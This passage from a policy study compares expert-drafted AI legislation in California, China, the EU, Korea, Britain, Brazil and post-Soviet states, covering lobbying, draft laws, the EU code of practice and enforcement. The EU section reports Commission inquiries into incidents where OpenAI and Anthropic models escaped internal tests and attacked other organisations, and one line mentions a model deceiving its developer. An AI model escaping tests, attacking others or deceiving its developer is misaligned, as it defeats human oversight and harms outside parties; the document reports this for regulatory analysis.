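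Lobbying records don't show who caused which cut to a bill. California's disclosure reports list the bills a company lobbied on but don't divide the money between them. Google spent about $10 million on lobbying in California in 2024 and about $3.5 million in 2025, according to Route Fifty (2026). The 2024 figure is weak evidence of a huge campaign against SB 1047, because LAist found that Google had paid large sums that summer to groups advertising against two bills that would have made technology companies fund journalism. Meta spent nearly $5 million in 2025, and Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* links part of that year's lobbying surge to a bill on children's chatbots.

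The lobbying totals also don't track the outcomes. Google spent much less in 2025 than in 2024, and SB 53 still lost its audit requirements. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024. That is a better sign of new interest, though the company was also fighting a separate bill on AI discrimination.

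A governor's veto power best explains the overall form of SB 53 and the loss of New York's release ban. Wiener had seen one bill vetoed, so he based the next on advice the governor had commissioned. Hochul's negotiators removed the ban directly. But that power matters only when the governor wants changes, and Pritzker had more formal power to propose them than Newsom did. Veto power also doesn't explain the removal of the audits well, because New York seems to have dropped them before Hochul's talks, and no statement from Newsom shows that he demanded their removal in California.

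Doubts about feasibility are more convincing for some provisions than for others. Under a ban on "unreasonable" risk, a court would have to judge precautions that specialists still disagree about. Anthropic raised this problem with SB 1047 while describing its own trouble applying its policy. Opponents made a similar argument against the Illinois audits. But feasibility doesn't easily explain why California dropped the audits from SB 53, since they wouldn't have started until 2030 and Illinois kept audits that begin in 2028. If California legislators had worried only about readiness, they could have kept the requirement and let the state postpone it.

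Weak state capacity can mean too little money or too little expertise. California's Department of Justice said it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to carry out SB 53, which its existing budget couldn't cover. This may help explain why legislators moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the attorney general's power to update the definitions. It doesn't explain why they dropped the audits, because developers would have hired and paid the auditors.

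Money was also a weak reason to abolish SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, which could have charged developers fees to cover its costs. Calvin mentions worries about "excessive institutional overhead", but Anthropic objected more specifically in its letter that the officials would have broad powers and no experience of building frontier models. New York later funded its office with fees from developers, but that doesn't address the lack of experience. A drafter who proposes a new regulator should also specify how it will recruit people who have built frontier models, for example by exempting some posts from normal civil service pay.

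## China's scholar-drafted AI laws

Chinese scholars have published at least three draft AI laws, in 2023, 2024 and October 2026. By late 2026 the Chinese government had not published a draft of its own. Several ideas in the first two scholars' drafts also appear in binding Chinese rules, but officials had most of these ideas first.

### How expert suggestion drafts work

In China, a government department often writes the official draft of a law, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most national laws, normally considers it three times before voting. Scholars therefore try to reach the officials who write the first draft, whereas an American advocacy group has to find a legislator to introduce its bill. An office may commission a text from scholars, or they may write one unasked once the government says it plans a law. Webster and Zhou explain in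 *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2023 draft, that such texts sometimes contribute directly to the legislature's work and sometimes have no effect.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 shows little trace of a draft produced in 2005 by a team that included Zhou Hanhua, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. A government office had asked the team to work on data protection, but official work stalled for years after the draft. By the time work resumed, technology and law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted. Zhou had also argued for a new agency devoted to data protection. The 2021 law instead has the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinate the work, which several government bodies still share.

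Scholars can have more success with the structure of a law. In the civil code debate, Wang Liming wanted a separate book on personality rights, such as privacy and reputation, and Liang Huixing opposed it. The 2020 code includes that book. However, it has no book of general rules on obligations, even though both men's rival teams had included one in their drafts.

### The Model AI Law

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward an AI law. That August a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 1.0 of its Model AI Law, offering it as a reference for legislators.

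The draft's main tool is a negative list of products and services that need a permit from the National AI Office. China already uses such lists for foreign investment, where businesses that aren't on the list face no special restrictions. The draft leaves the office to choose every item on the AI list. The office would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm an attack or misuse would cause.

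Suppose the list includes AI that controls power grids. In the translation published by DigiChina, a company that wants to build such a system goes through these steps:

1. It applies before development starts. It must be a legal entity set up in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff and an emergency plan. It also submits a security assessment.
2. The office checks the paperwork within 10 working days. It then has 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and can take 10 more.
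3. The permit states how long it lasts and what it covers. If a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the risk, the company must apply again.
4. After a major security incident, the office can suspend the permit, and can revoke it if the company doesn't fix the problem in time.

A company whose product isn't on the list can launch it first and file some basic information within 10 working days.

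The third step could cause the most trouble. Developers update their models constantly, and the draft doesn't say how much the risk must change before a new application is due. A cautious company might apply for every update and wait weeks each time.

Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, have extra duties whether or not their models are on the list. They must manage risks to national security and the public, and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, mostly outsiders, to supervise the model's development.

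Version 1.0 has numbering errors that would matter in a real law. The fine for working without a permit cites Article 32, which lets people ask the office questions, instead of Article 24, which requires the permit. The general penalty clause covers articles starting at 34, so it omits Article 33, which requires security testing before release. The drafters probably moved articles without updating the references.

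### What changed by version 3.0

The negative list has survived both revisions. Most of the additions help developers.

Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, had pointed out that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models separately. Version 2.0, released in April 2024, added detail on open source and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

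Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, describe a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, along with tax incentives for smaller firms. This version also protects whistleblowers, whereas version 1.0 let anyone report unlawful work on a listed system but didn't bar employers from punishing those who did. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports on an updated academic text, probably an early release of version 3.0, that would also clarify when developers of open-source foundation models can train on copyrighted work.

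### The 2024 Scholars' Draft

Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, led the rival draft. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would leave regulation to existing government departments, each in its own field. A company would need a licence only where another law required one.

The draft puts its heavier duties on "critical AI". This covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above "a certain level" of computation, parameters and use, which the draft doesn't quantify. A provider has seven working days to register after officials tell it that its system is critical, so the system may already be on the market. Under the Model AI Law, a company couldn't start developing a listed system without approval.

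The articles on copyright favour developers. A company could train a model on copyrighted work without permission or payment if the training had a different purpose from the work's original one, didn't interfere with the work's normal use, and didn't unreasonably harm the owner. The company would have to mark the source "in a conspicuous manner". This is impractical for text from millions of websites, and the draft doesn't say where the marks should go. A newspaper could argue that a chatbot which summarises its articles takes away its readers, which might count as unreasonable harm.

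Liability would depend on whether the AI is critical. If a shopping assistant caused a loss, its provider would pay only if it had failed to meet a duty under the law. If a critical system that advises on medicine recommended a dangerous dose, the provider would pay unless it could prove that it wasn't at fault. In serious circumstances, courts could award punitive damages against anyone who knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing. The provider of an underlying foundation model would share liability if it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model illegally and failed to act, but this rule wouldn't apply to open-source models.

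### The two drafts compared on safety

| | Model AI Law 1.0, August 2023 | Scholars' Draft, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordinating mechanism |
| Approval | Permit before development or release, if on the negative list | Registration after officials classify a system as critical |
| Safety assessment | Security testing before release; permit applicants submit an assessment | Risk assessment before release, then every year for critical AI |
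| Incidents | Report them; suspend the product if the fault arose in development | Report major ones; emergency plan for critical AI |
| Human control | People can take over a listed system at any time | Human supervision; right to reject fully automated decisions |
| Advanced systems | Independent body supervises foundation models | "Value alignment" and regular assessments for general-purpose AI |
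| Open source | No separate rule | Free and open-source AI is exempt |
| Maximum fine | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue |

Neither draft requires a developer to test whether its model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and neither specifies a test result that would block release. If such a model were on the negative list, the National AI Office could refuse a permit on the grounds that the company lacked "safe and controllable" technical measures. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could carry out its own assessment, which would have to cover bias, the public interest, ethics review and whether the safeguards suit the risk. No official would have to approve the assessment before release.

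The Model AI Law has a stronger rule on incidents than the Scholars' Draft. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and starts leaking customers' details, the bank must tell its customers, the authorities and the model's developer. If the developer finds that the fault arose during development, it must warn every other company that provides the model and suspend the product until it has fixed the problem. None of the American state laws has a duty like this. The Scholars' Draft requires companies to deal with incidents and report major ones "promptly", and leaves the details to later regulations. Neither text sets a deadline in hours or days.

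The two texts also treat human control differently. The Model AI Law requires companies that provide a listed system to others to ensure that a person can step in while it is running, so this duty may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. The Scholars' Draft focuses more on who makes a decision. For example, it would allow judges, doctors and officials to use AI output only as a reference.

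Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft has drawn attention because its heading is usually translated as referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The draft defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields, a definition that fits an ordinary chatbot. Developers would have to make such systems trustworthy through "value alignment", which means making the systems' behaviour match human values. They would also have to report their safety assessments to the authorities. The draft doesn't explain how an official would check for alignment.

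The exemption for free and open-source AI could remove much of this protection. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their most capable models, and those models might fall outside the law entirely. The draft doesn't define "open-source" or address companies that give away a model's weights but charge for access to a copy they host.

In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. At least four of the five authors are also listed as drafters of version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, so they are not hostile critics of it.

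### How much of the text was already law

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who contributed to the DigiChina forum, noticed that version 1.0 defers in many places to existing standards and regulations. Both drafts also reuse whole clauses from Chinese law:

- The Scholars' Draft takes its fines almost word for word from the Personal Information Protection Law, including the 5% maximum and the power to ban managers from similar jobs. The Model AI Law uses the same scale with a 4% maximum.
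- The same law already makes the largest internet platforms set up an independent supervisory body, composed mainly of outsiders, and publish social responsibility reports. The Model AI Law applies both duties to foundation models.
- The rules for critical AI follow those for critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks. Operators of that infrastructure already need a dedicated security department and a yearly assessment, and must report mergers.
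- Companies that file under the Model AI Law would supply nearly the same information, by the same 10-day deadline, as under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

Borrowing from existing law makes a draft easier for officials to accept, because they have already enforced similar rules. It also makes the scholars' influence harder to trace. If China's eventual AI law has a 5% fine, that fine will probably come from the 2021 law rather than from the scholars.

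The scholars added more of their own in other provisions. Negative lists already existed, but combining one with an AI permit system run by a single national office was new. The recall-like duty to suspend a faulty model, the rule on training data and the value alignment clause also go well beyond the laws the drafters borrowed from.

### Where the official law stands

The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

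In its 2026 plan, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Under the NPC's plan for the same year, the relevant bodies need only research and draft the law, with deliberation to follow "as circumstances allow", according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). This makes the AI law one of the preparatory projects, which have no date for a first reading.

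On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the NPC's Standing Committee closed a session at which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but mentions no domestic AI law. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from first reading to passage. At that pace, even an AI bill introduced at the end of 2026 wouldn't become law until late 2027.

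Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same academy as Zhou Hui, defends the delay. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi describes a strategy of writing narrow rules for urgent problems first and a unified law once officials understand the technology and its uses well enough. Zhi worries that a comprehensive law written too early would contain little but vague principles. The government's actions since 2022 fit this strategy. A wish to protect the industry may explain the delay just as well, since Zhi also wants the law to put innovation first, and the phrase "healthy development" suggests the same motive. Both explanations could be true, and the public plans don't show how much weight officials gave to each.

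Scholars haven't settled the law's basic design either. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, argues that a law built around lists of risks would treat very different systems alike. That objection applies to a negative list whatever officials put on it. The essay proposes matching regulation to what a system can do and the task it performs.

### Ideas that reached binding rules another way

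China can adopt an idea through regulations, technical standards or amendments to other laws, without passing an AI law. The table compares ideas in the two drafts with official rules and with the earliest official version of each idea.

| Idea in the scholars' drafts | Related official rule | Earlier official version |
|---|---|---|
| Filing for AI services | Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Algorithm rules, 2022 |
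| Reporting of incidents | Cybersecurity incident measures, November 2025 | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 |
| Visible and hidden labels on AI content | Labelling rules, September 2025 | Technical guide, August 2023 |
| List of risky AI that needs outside approval | AI ethics measures, April 2026 | Draft ethics rules, April 2023 |
| Licences for self-driving cars | Road traffic bill, first reading August 2026 | Proposed revision, 2021 |
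| National AI Office | None | None |
| Free use of copyrighted training data | None | None |
| Value alignment | None binding | None |

Standards officials were already developing labels for AI-generated content when the scholars proposed them, though the labelling rules look most like a success for the scholars. An official technical guide described visible and hidden marks in August 2023. The Scholars' Draft of March 2024 required a hidden label in AI-generated content and a visible one where the public might be misled. Six months later the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules with both kinds of label, and these took effect in September 2025 alongside a compulsory national standard.

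The ethics measures come closest to the negative list. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that they require outside experts to review certain high-risk work, including AI that can mobilise public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. Companies must also show proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms. A developer of such a system therefore needs outside approval, as under the Model AI Law, but from a panel of experts rather than a national licensing office. The science ministry had proposed a similar list for research in April 2023, four months before the Model AI Law appeared, so the list can't have come from the scholars.

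China's incident deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other companies have four. But the measures cover damage to networks, data and the services that depend on them. If a model deceived its developer without causing such damage, the company probably wouldn't have to report it.

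The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, was the first national law with a general clause on AI. The clause promises that the state will support AI research and improve ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500 notes that the clause creates no detailed duties but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. Its wording is so general that it could have come from either draft, earlier policy documents or none of them.

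Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026) describes the traffic bill's new chapter on the conditions under which self-driving cars can use public roads. The Scholars' Draft would require licences to test and operate such cars. But a proposed 2021 revision of the same law, cited by Wang and colleagues, already dealt with self-driving cars.

China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework gives scholars another way to influence AI policy. The government wrote version 2.0 with research organisations, professional institutions and leading companies, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

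*AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run weekly 瞭望, presents city and provincial AI laws as trial runs for national safety rules. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that such laws mostly repeated existing rules and promoted local industry. Newer local laws will test very little unless they impose duties of their own.

### Do the drafts have influence?

The scholars clearly have access to officials. The drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Zhang Linghan sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The drafts also gave people in the debate specific texts to argue about. The leaders of both drafts contributed to a symposium in *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024). The editors observed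 that most scholars now supported speeding up AI legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

Access doesn't show that officials took anything from the drafts. An adviser who helps write one may just as easily bring the government's ideas to the scholars, and the dates in the table suggest that this happened often. Three years after version 1.0, China has not created a National AI Office or made the permit system law, and its regulators have kept writing separate rules for separate problems.

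The 2005 data protection draft shows the risk of delay. Zhou Hui's team has reduced that risk by revising its text twice, but it faces more competition. Caixin reported that Zhejiang University released its own suggested AI law in October 2026, so officials who want a scholarly text can now choose from at least three.

An official draft, when one appears, will allow a fairer test of the scholars' influence. Fines, filing rules and yearly assessments will prove little, because officials could copy those from existing law. The evidence would be stronger if the draft required every company that provides a faulty model to suspend it, or let developers train on copyrighted work if they marked the source.

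## Expert drafting in Europe, Korea, Britain, Brazil and the post-Soviet states

Chinese scholars wrote complete drafts of AI laws with no assurance that officials would use them. In the EU and Brazil, public bodies asked outside experts to do the drafting. British experts wrote bills without a request from the government, while Korean legislators merged their own bills. An assembly of post-Soviet parliamentarians adopted a model law for its members to copy.

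### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use. A system that ranked job applicants would count as high-risk, but the proposal set no separate requirements for the general-purpose model it was built on.

National governments in the Council of the EU first added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in November 2021, mainly to exclude it from the rules. In December 2022, the week after ChatGPT came out, they agreed that general-purpose AI should meet some of the rules for high-risk systems, and left the Commission to decide how in a later act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on "foundation models". Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and document the risks that remained.

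The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, had lobbied for such rules since 2021. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which focuses more on harms such as discrimination and corporate power, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, and more than 50 experts and organisations signed it.

The main opposition came late, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the rules.

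On 1 December Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published a proposed compromise that put light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on the most capable. Negotiators agreed on a two-tier law about a week later. But they had been discussing tiers since October, so the idea didn't start with the Stanford proposal.

The act states the heavier duties only in broad terms and leaves the detail to the code of practice, as CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) explains. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) links the vague provisions to the late arrival of general-purpose AI in the negotiations. Lack of technical knowledge was probably another reason, since governments had already postponed the details in 2022. But at that time they planned for the Commission to write the rules, so the choice of a voluntary code that developers could help to shape looks more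 like a concession to France, Germany and Italy.

### Thirteen experts write the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first planned to prepare the code in private. After public and political pressure, it appointed independent experts as chairs, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in four working groups, most of them academics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. The vice-chairs included Bommasani and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that had proposed risk assessments and outside scrutiny for frontier models.

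Anderljung and Bommasani had therefore moved from proposing rules to helping write them. Their involvement doesn't show that the code came from their papers, because the drafters also named the AI Act, the Seoul commitments and existing company practice among their sources, and all of these included some form of risk assessment.

The experts wrote each draft, then invited comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft drew 354, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Most participants had little chance to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes working group meetings with online polls and ten preselected speakers. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

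The third draft, from March 2025, drew so much criticism that the drafting paused while developers gave more input. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the act's deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the code, including those on transparency and copyright.

### What changed between drafts

The list of risks that every signatory must assess got shorter:

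| Version | Risks that developers must treat as systemic | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, but with automated AI research under loss of human oversight | Compulsory |
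| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | For possible consideration |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Part of a wider search for other risks |

Suppose thousands of employers use one model to screen applications, and it gives older applicants lower scores. The first two drafts required the developer to treat discrimination on that scale as a systemic risk. Under the final code, the developer must consider risks to fundamental rights when it looks for further systemic risks, but it can conclude that this discrimination doesn't qualify.

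One legal argument for the change is that the AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the experts had already listed that test among their criteria in the second draft and still kept discrimination on the compulsory list, so the definition alone doesn't explain why they moved discrimination off that list three months later. Developers' objections are a plausible reason, although the drafts don't attribute the change to them.

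In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office warned that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all developers, including those that don't sign the code, and that the list might belong in official guidelines instead. Although experts were writing the code, officials could decide to handle a subject themselves.

The experts also softened a second provision, on publication. The first draft required developers to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. Developers could remove information only if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The final code requires them to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

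In the earlier example of a trial with amateur volunteers, outsiders could have read most of the results under the first draft. Under the final code they might get a general description, though the AI Office still receives the full report. Developers reasonably objected to the first draft because the act requires them to give information to regulators but not to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 does require them to publish one, so on this point it gives the public more information than the European rules do, although it is a lighter law.

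Similarly, the first draft required developers to report near misses to the AI Office, but the final code mentions them mainly as background information that may help explain a serious incident.

One provision became firmer. The first draft let a company set conditions for halting a model and then continue anyway if it presented a suitable cost-benefit analysis. The final code allows a company to proceed only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable, though the company still sets its own level of acceptable risk.

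*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry significantly shaped the code. The timing supports this, since developers met separately with the chairs and had a further round of talks before the final text. But the experts also kept duties that developers might have wanted removed, such as external evaluation, which the act itself doesn't mandate.

### Who signed

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter. Most of the 21 don't build models near the frontier, so the safety chapter matters to only a few of them.

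Meta refused to sign and complained that the code restricts innovation. Chinese developers had not signed either by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This is a serious gap, because Europeans can download many capable Chinese models. If these developers offer their models in the EU, they have to show some other way that they comply with the act.

Companies that decline to sign also miss out on the legal certainty signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* overstates this benefit by describing a "presumption of conformity" with the act. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the experts wrote from the first draft onwards that following it isn't conclusive evidence.

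### What the Commission can enforce

The act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

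The digital omnibus, a set of amendments to EU technology law, didn't delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The part of the act that legislators added last is therefore in force before the part the Commission first proposed.

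The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

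Drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. Legal experts doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, and the models escaped during internal tests.

Both sides can cite the text. The act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. But it also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, a duty that would mean little if the act covered nothing before release. A drafter who wants a law to cover internal testing should list the duties that begin before release and exclude them from any research exemption.

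Enforcement also depends on what companies tell the AI Office. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups call on the EU to build up its own capacity to check developers' claims about computation and test results. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, one of those groups, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

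### Korea's merged bills

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators had introduced 19 bills on AI, which a committee merged into one text. No draft by outside scholars is clearly its source.

The main safety duty, in Article 32, covers AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government sets by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The decree sets the threshold at the American figure of 10²⁶ operations and adds further conditions.

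The most likely model for the duty is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the summit Korea co-hosted seven months earlier. The companies agreed to "identify, assess and manage risks" and to assess them across the AI life cycle. Korean legislators could also have adapted the EU's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk, and both the EU and the United States had already used computation thresholds. Comparing the 19 bills by date would show whether any bill from before the summit included the duty.

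Experts had a clearer role after the act passed, when the ministry brought in lawyers and academics to help prepare the decree and guidelines. They were adding detail to a weak law. A company that breaks the safety duty is fined only if it then ignores an order to comply, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The developer in the earlier example, whose model earns $20 million a day, would earn that in about a minute and a half. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

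### Two British bills without government support

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer and let those auditors examine its systems.

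The bill has no computation or revenue threshold, so a shop with a customer service chatbot would have the same basic duties as OpenAI. Many of those duties would not apply until a minister made regulations. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for a general election before the House of Commons could consider it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

Members of the Lords can introduce bills easily, but these bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time in the Commons. The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek its own rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

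The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a complete model statute in April 2024. Robin Allen and Dee Masters, barristers who specialise in AI and discrimination law, led the drafting. An advisory committee included academics, members of several political parties and the trade body techUK.

The TUC's bill deals with AI at work. If a warehouse wanted to use software to choose which staff to dismiss, it would first have to assess the risks and consult the workers. A dismissed worker could demand a personal explanation and a human review. If the worker brought a discrimination claim, the employer would have to prove that it had not discriminated. The bill would not address models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

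In December 2025, Parliament passed the large Employment Rights Act without the AI risk assessments the TUC had proposed. The TUC was close to the governing party and had offered a finished text, and the government was already legislating on employment, so the drafting is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Ministers may have wanted to avoid imposing more duties on employers who were already resisting the rest of the act, or to leave AI for separate legislation.

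### Brazil's commission of jurists

In 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed 18 jurists to write a text that could replace three existing AI bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The jurists held public hearings and that December delivered a report of more than 900 pages, which included a complete draft law. Pacheco introduced their draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

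The commission had what the Center for AI Policy lacked in Washington, a powerful legislator who had asked for the text and was ready to introduce it. But senators could still amend it, and a temporary committee worked on the bill for over a year before the Senate passed it in December 2024. The changes went both ways:

- Liability became weaker. The jurists wanted strict liability for harm from high-risk AI. The Senate's text relies on existing civil and consumer law. Brazilian consumer law already imposes strict liability for defective products, so the change matters most to people harmed outside a consumer relationship.
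- Incident reporting survived. Companies would have to tell the authorities about serious security incidents.
- Duties on powerful general-purpose models became stronger. The jurists finished their work within days of ChatGPT's release and had written little about such models. The Senate added duties to test for and manage systemic risks.

The Senate therefore added the provisions closest to frontier safety when it revised the jurists' draft. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee on it in 2025. The Chamber must approve the bill before it can become law, and the Senate must consider any amendments the deputies make.

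### The post-Soviet model law

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) is an association of former Soviet republics. Its Interparliamentary Assembly, made up of delegations from national parliaments, has adopted hundreds of model laws since the 1990s. Each country decides whether to use them. In April 2025 the assembly adopted a model law on AI technologies. Researchers at Belarus's National Academy of Sciences led the drafting.

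It is unclear whether the CIS model law influenced the dedicated AI law that Kazakhstan passed in November 2025. The Kazakh law bans uses such as social scoring and manipulation, sorts AI systems by risk and requires labels on AI-generated content. Its bans look more like those in the EU AI Act, and Kazakh legislators were already working on their bill when the assembly adopted the model law. But the Kazakh drafters could have seen earlier versions of the CIS text, so the dates don't rule out some borrowing.

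Shared features such as risk levels can't settle the question, because most AI laws since 2021 have them. A Belarusian AI law, if passed, would be a better test, because Belarus's academy prepared the model law.

### What each route let through

| Text | Who held the pen | Who could change it | Does it bind? | What happened to the safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Thirteen appointed experts | The experts, after comments; the Commission could refuse to endorse it | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties | Model reports and external evaluation kept; publication and the risk list cut back |
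| Korea's AI Basic Act | Legislators, then the ministry with expert help | National Assembly; government by decree | Yes, with very small fines | Risk management and incident monitoring enacted |
| Lord Holmes's bill | One member of the Lords | Both houses of Parliament | No | Audits passed the Lords in 2024, then fell |
| TUC bill | Barristers and an advisory committee | The TUC, since Parliament never took it up | No | None enacted |
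| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | 18 jurists, then senators | Both houses of Congress | Not as passed by the Senate alone | Incident reporting kept; strict liability dropped; general-purpose duties added |
| CIS model law | Researchers in Belarus | The Interparliamentary Assembly | No | No clear trace in Kazakhstan's law |

The TUC's drafters had the most control over their text but the least effect on the law. Brazil's jurists got a complete draft into the legislature, but it was old by the time senators voted on it. The EU's experts had the narrowest job, since they could only spell out duties that legislators had already agreed, but they got the largest number of detailed safety provisions adopted.

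The EU's result owes a lot to the order of events. The political fight over whether to regulate these models had ended before the experts started writing, so developers could influence only how they would comply. They also had little to gain by stalling, because the act let the Commission impose its own common rules if the code wasn't ready by August 2025 or was inadequate. A legislature that hands the detail to experts should set a similar deadline and fallback, or companies that dislike the draft will have a reason to drag out the talks.

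## Keeping a provision once it is law

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms, but in December 2026 only California's SB 53 was in force. A state can lose a provision in five ways, and only amendment requires its own legislators to change their minds:

- Preemption: Congress passes a law that displaces the state's.
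- Litigation: a court finds that the provision breaks the US Constitution or conflicts with federal law.
- Amendment: the legislature weakens or replaces the provision, often before it takes effect.
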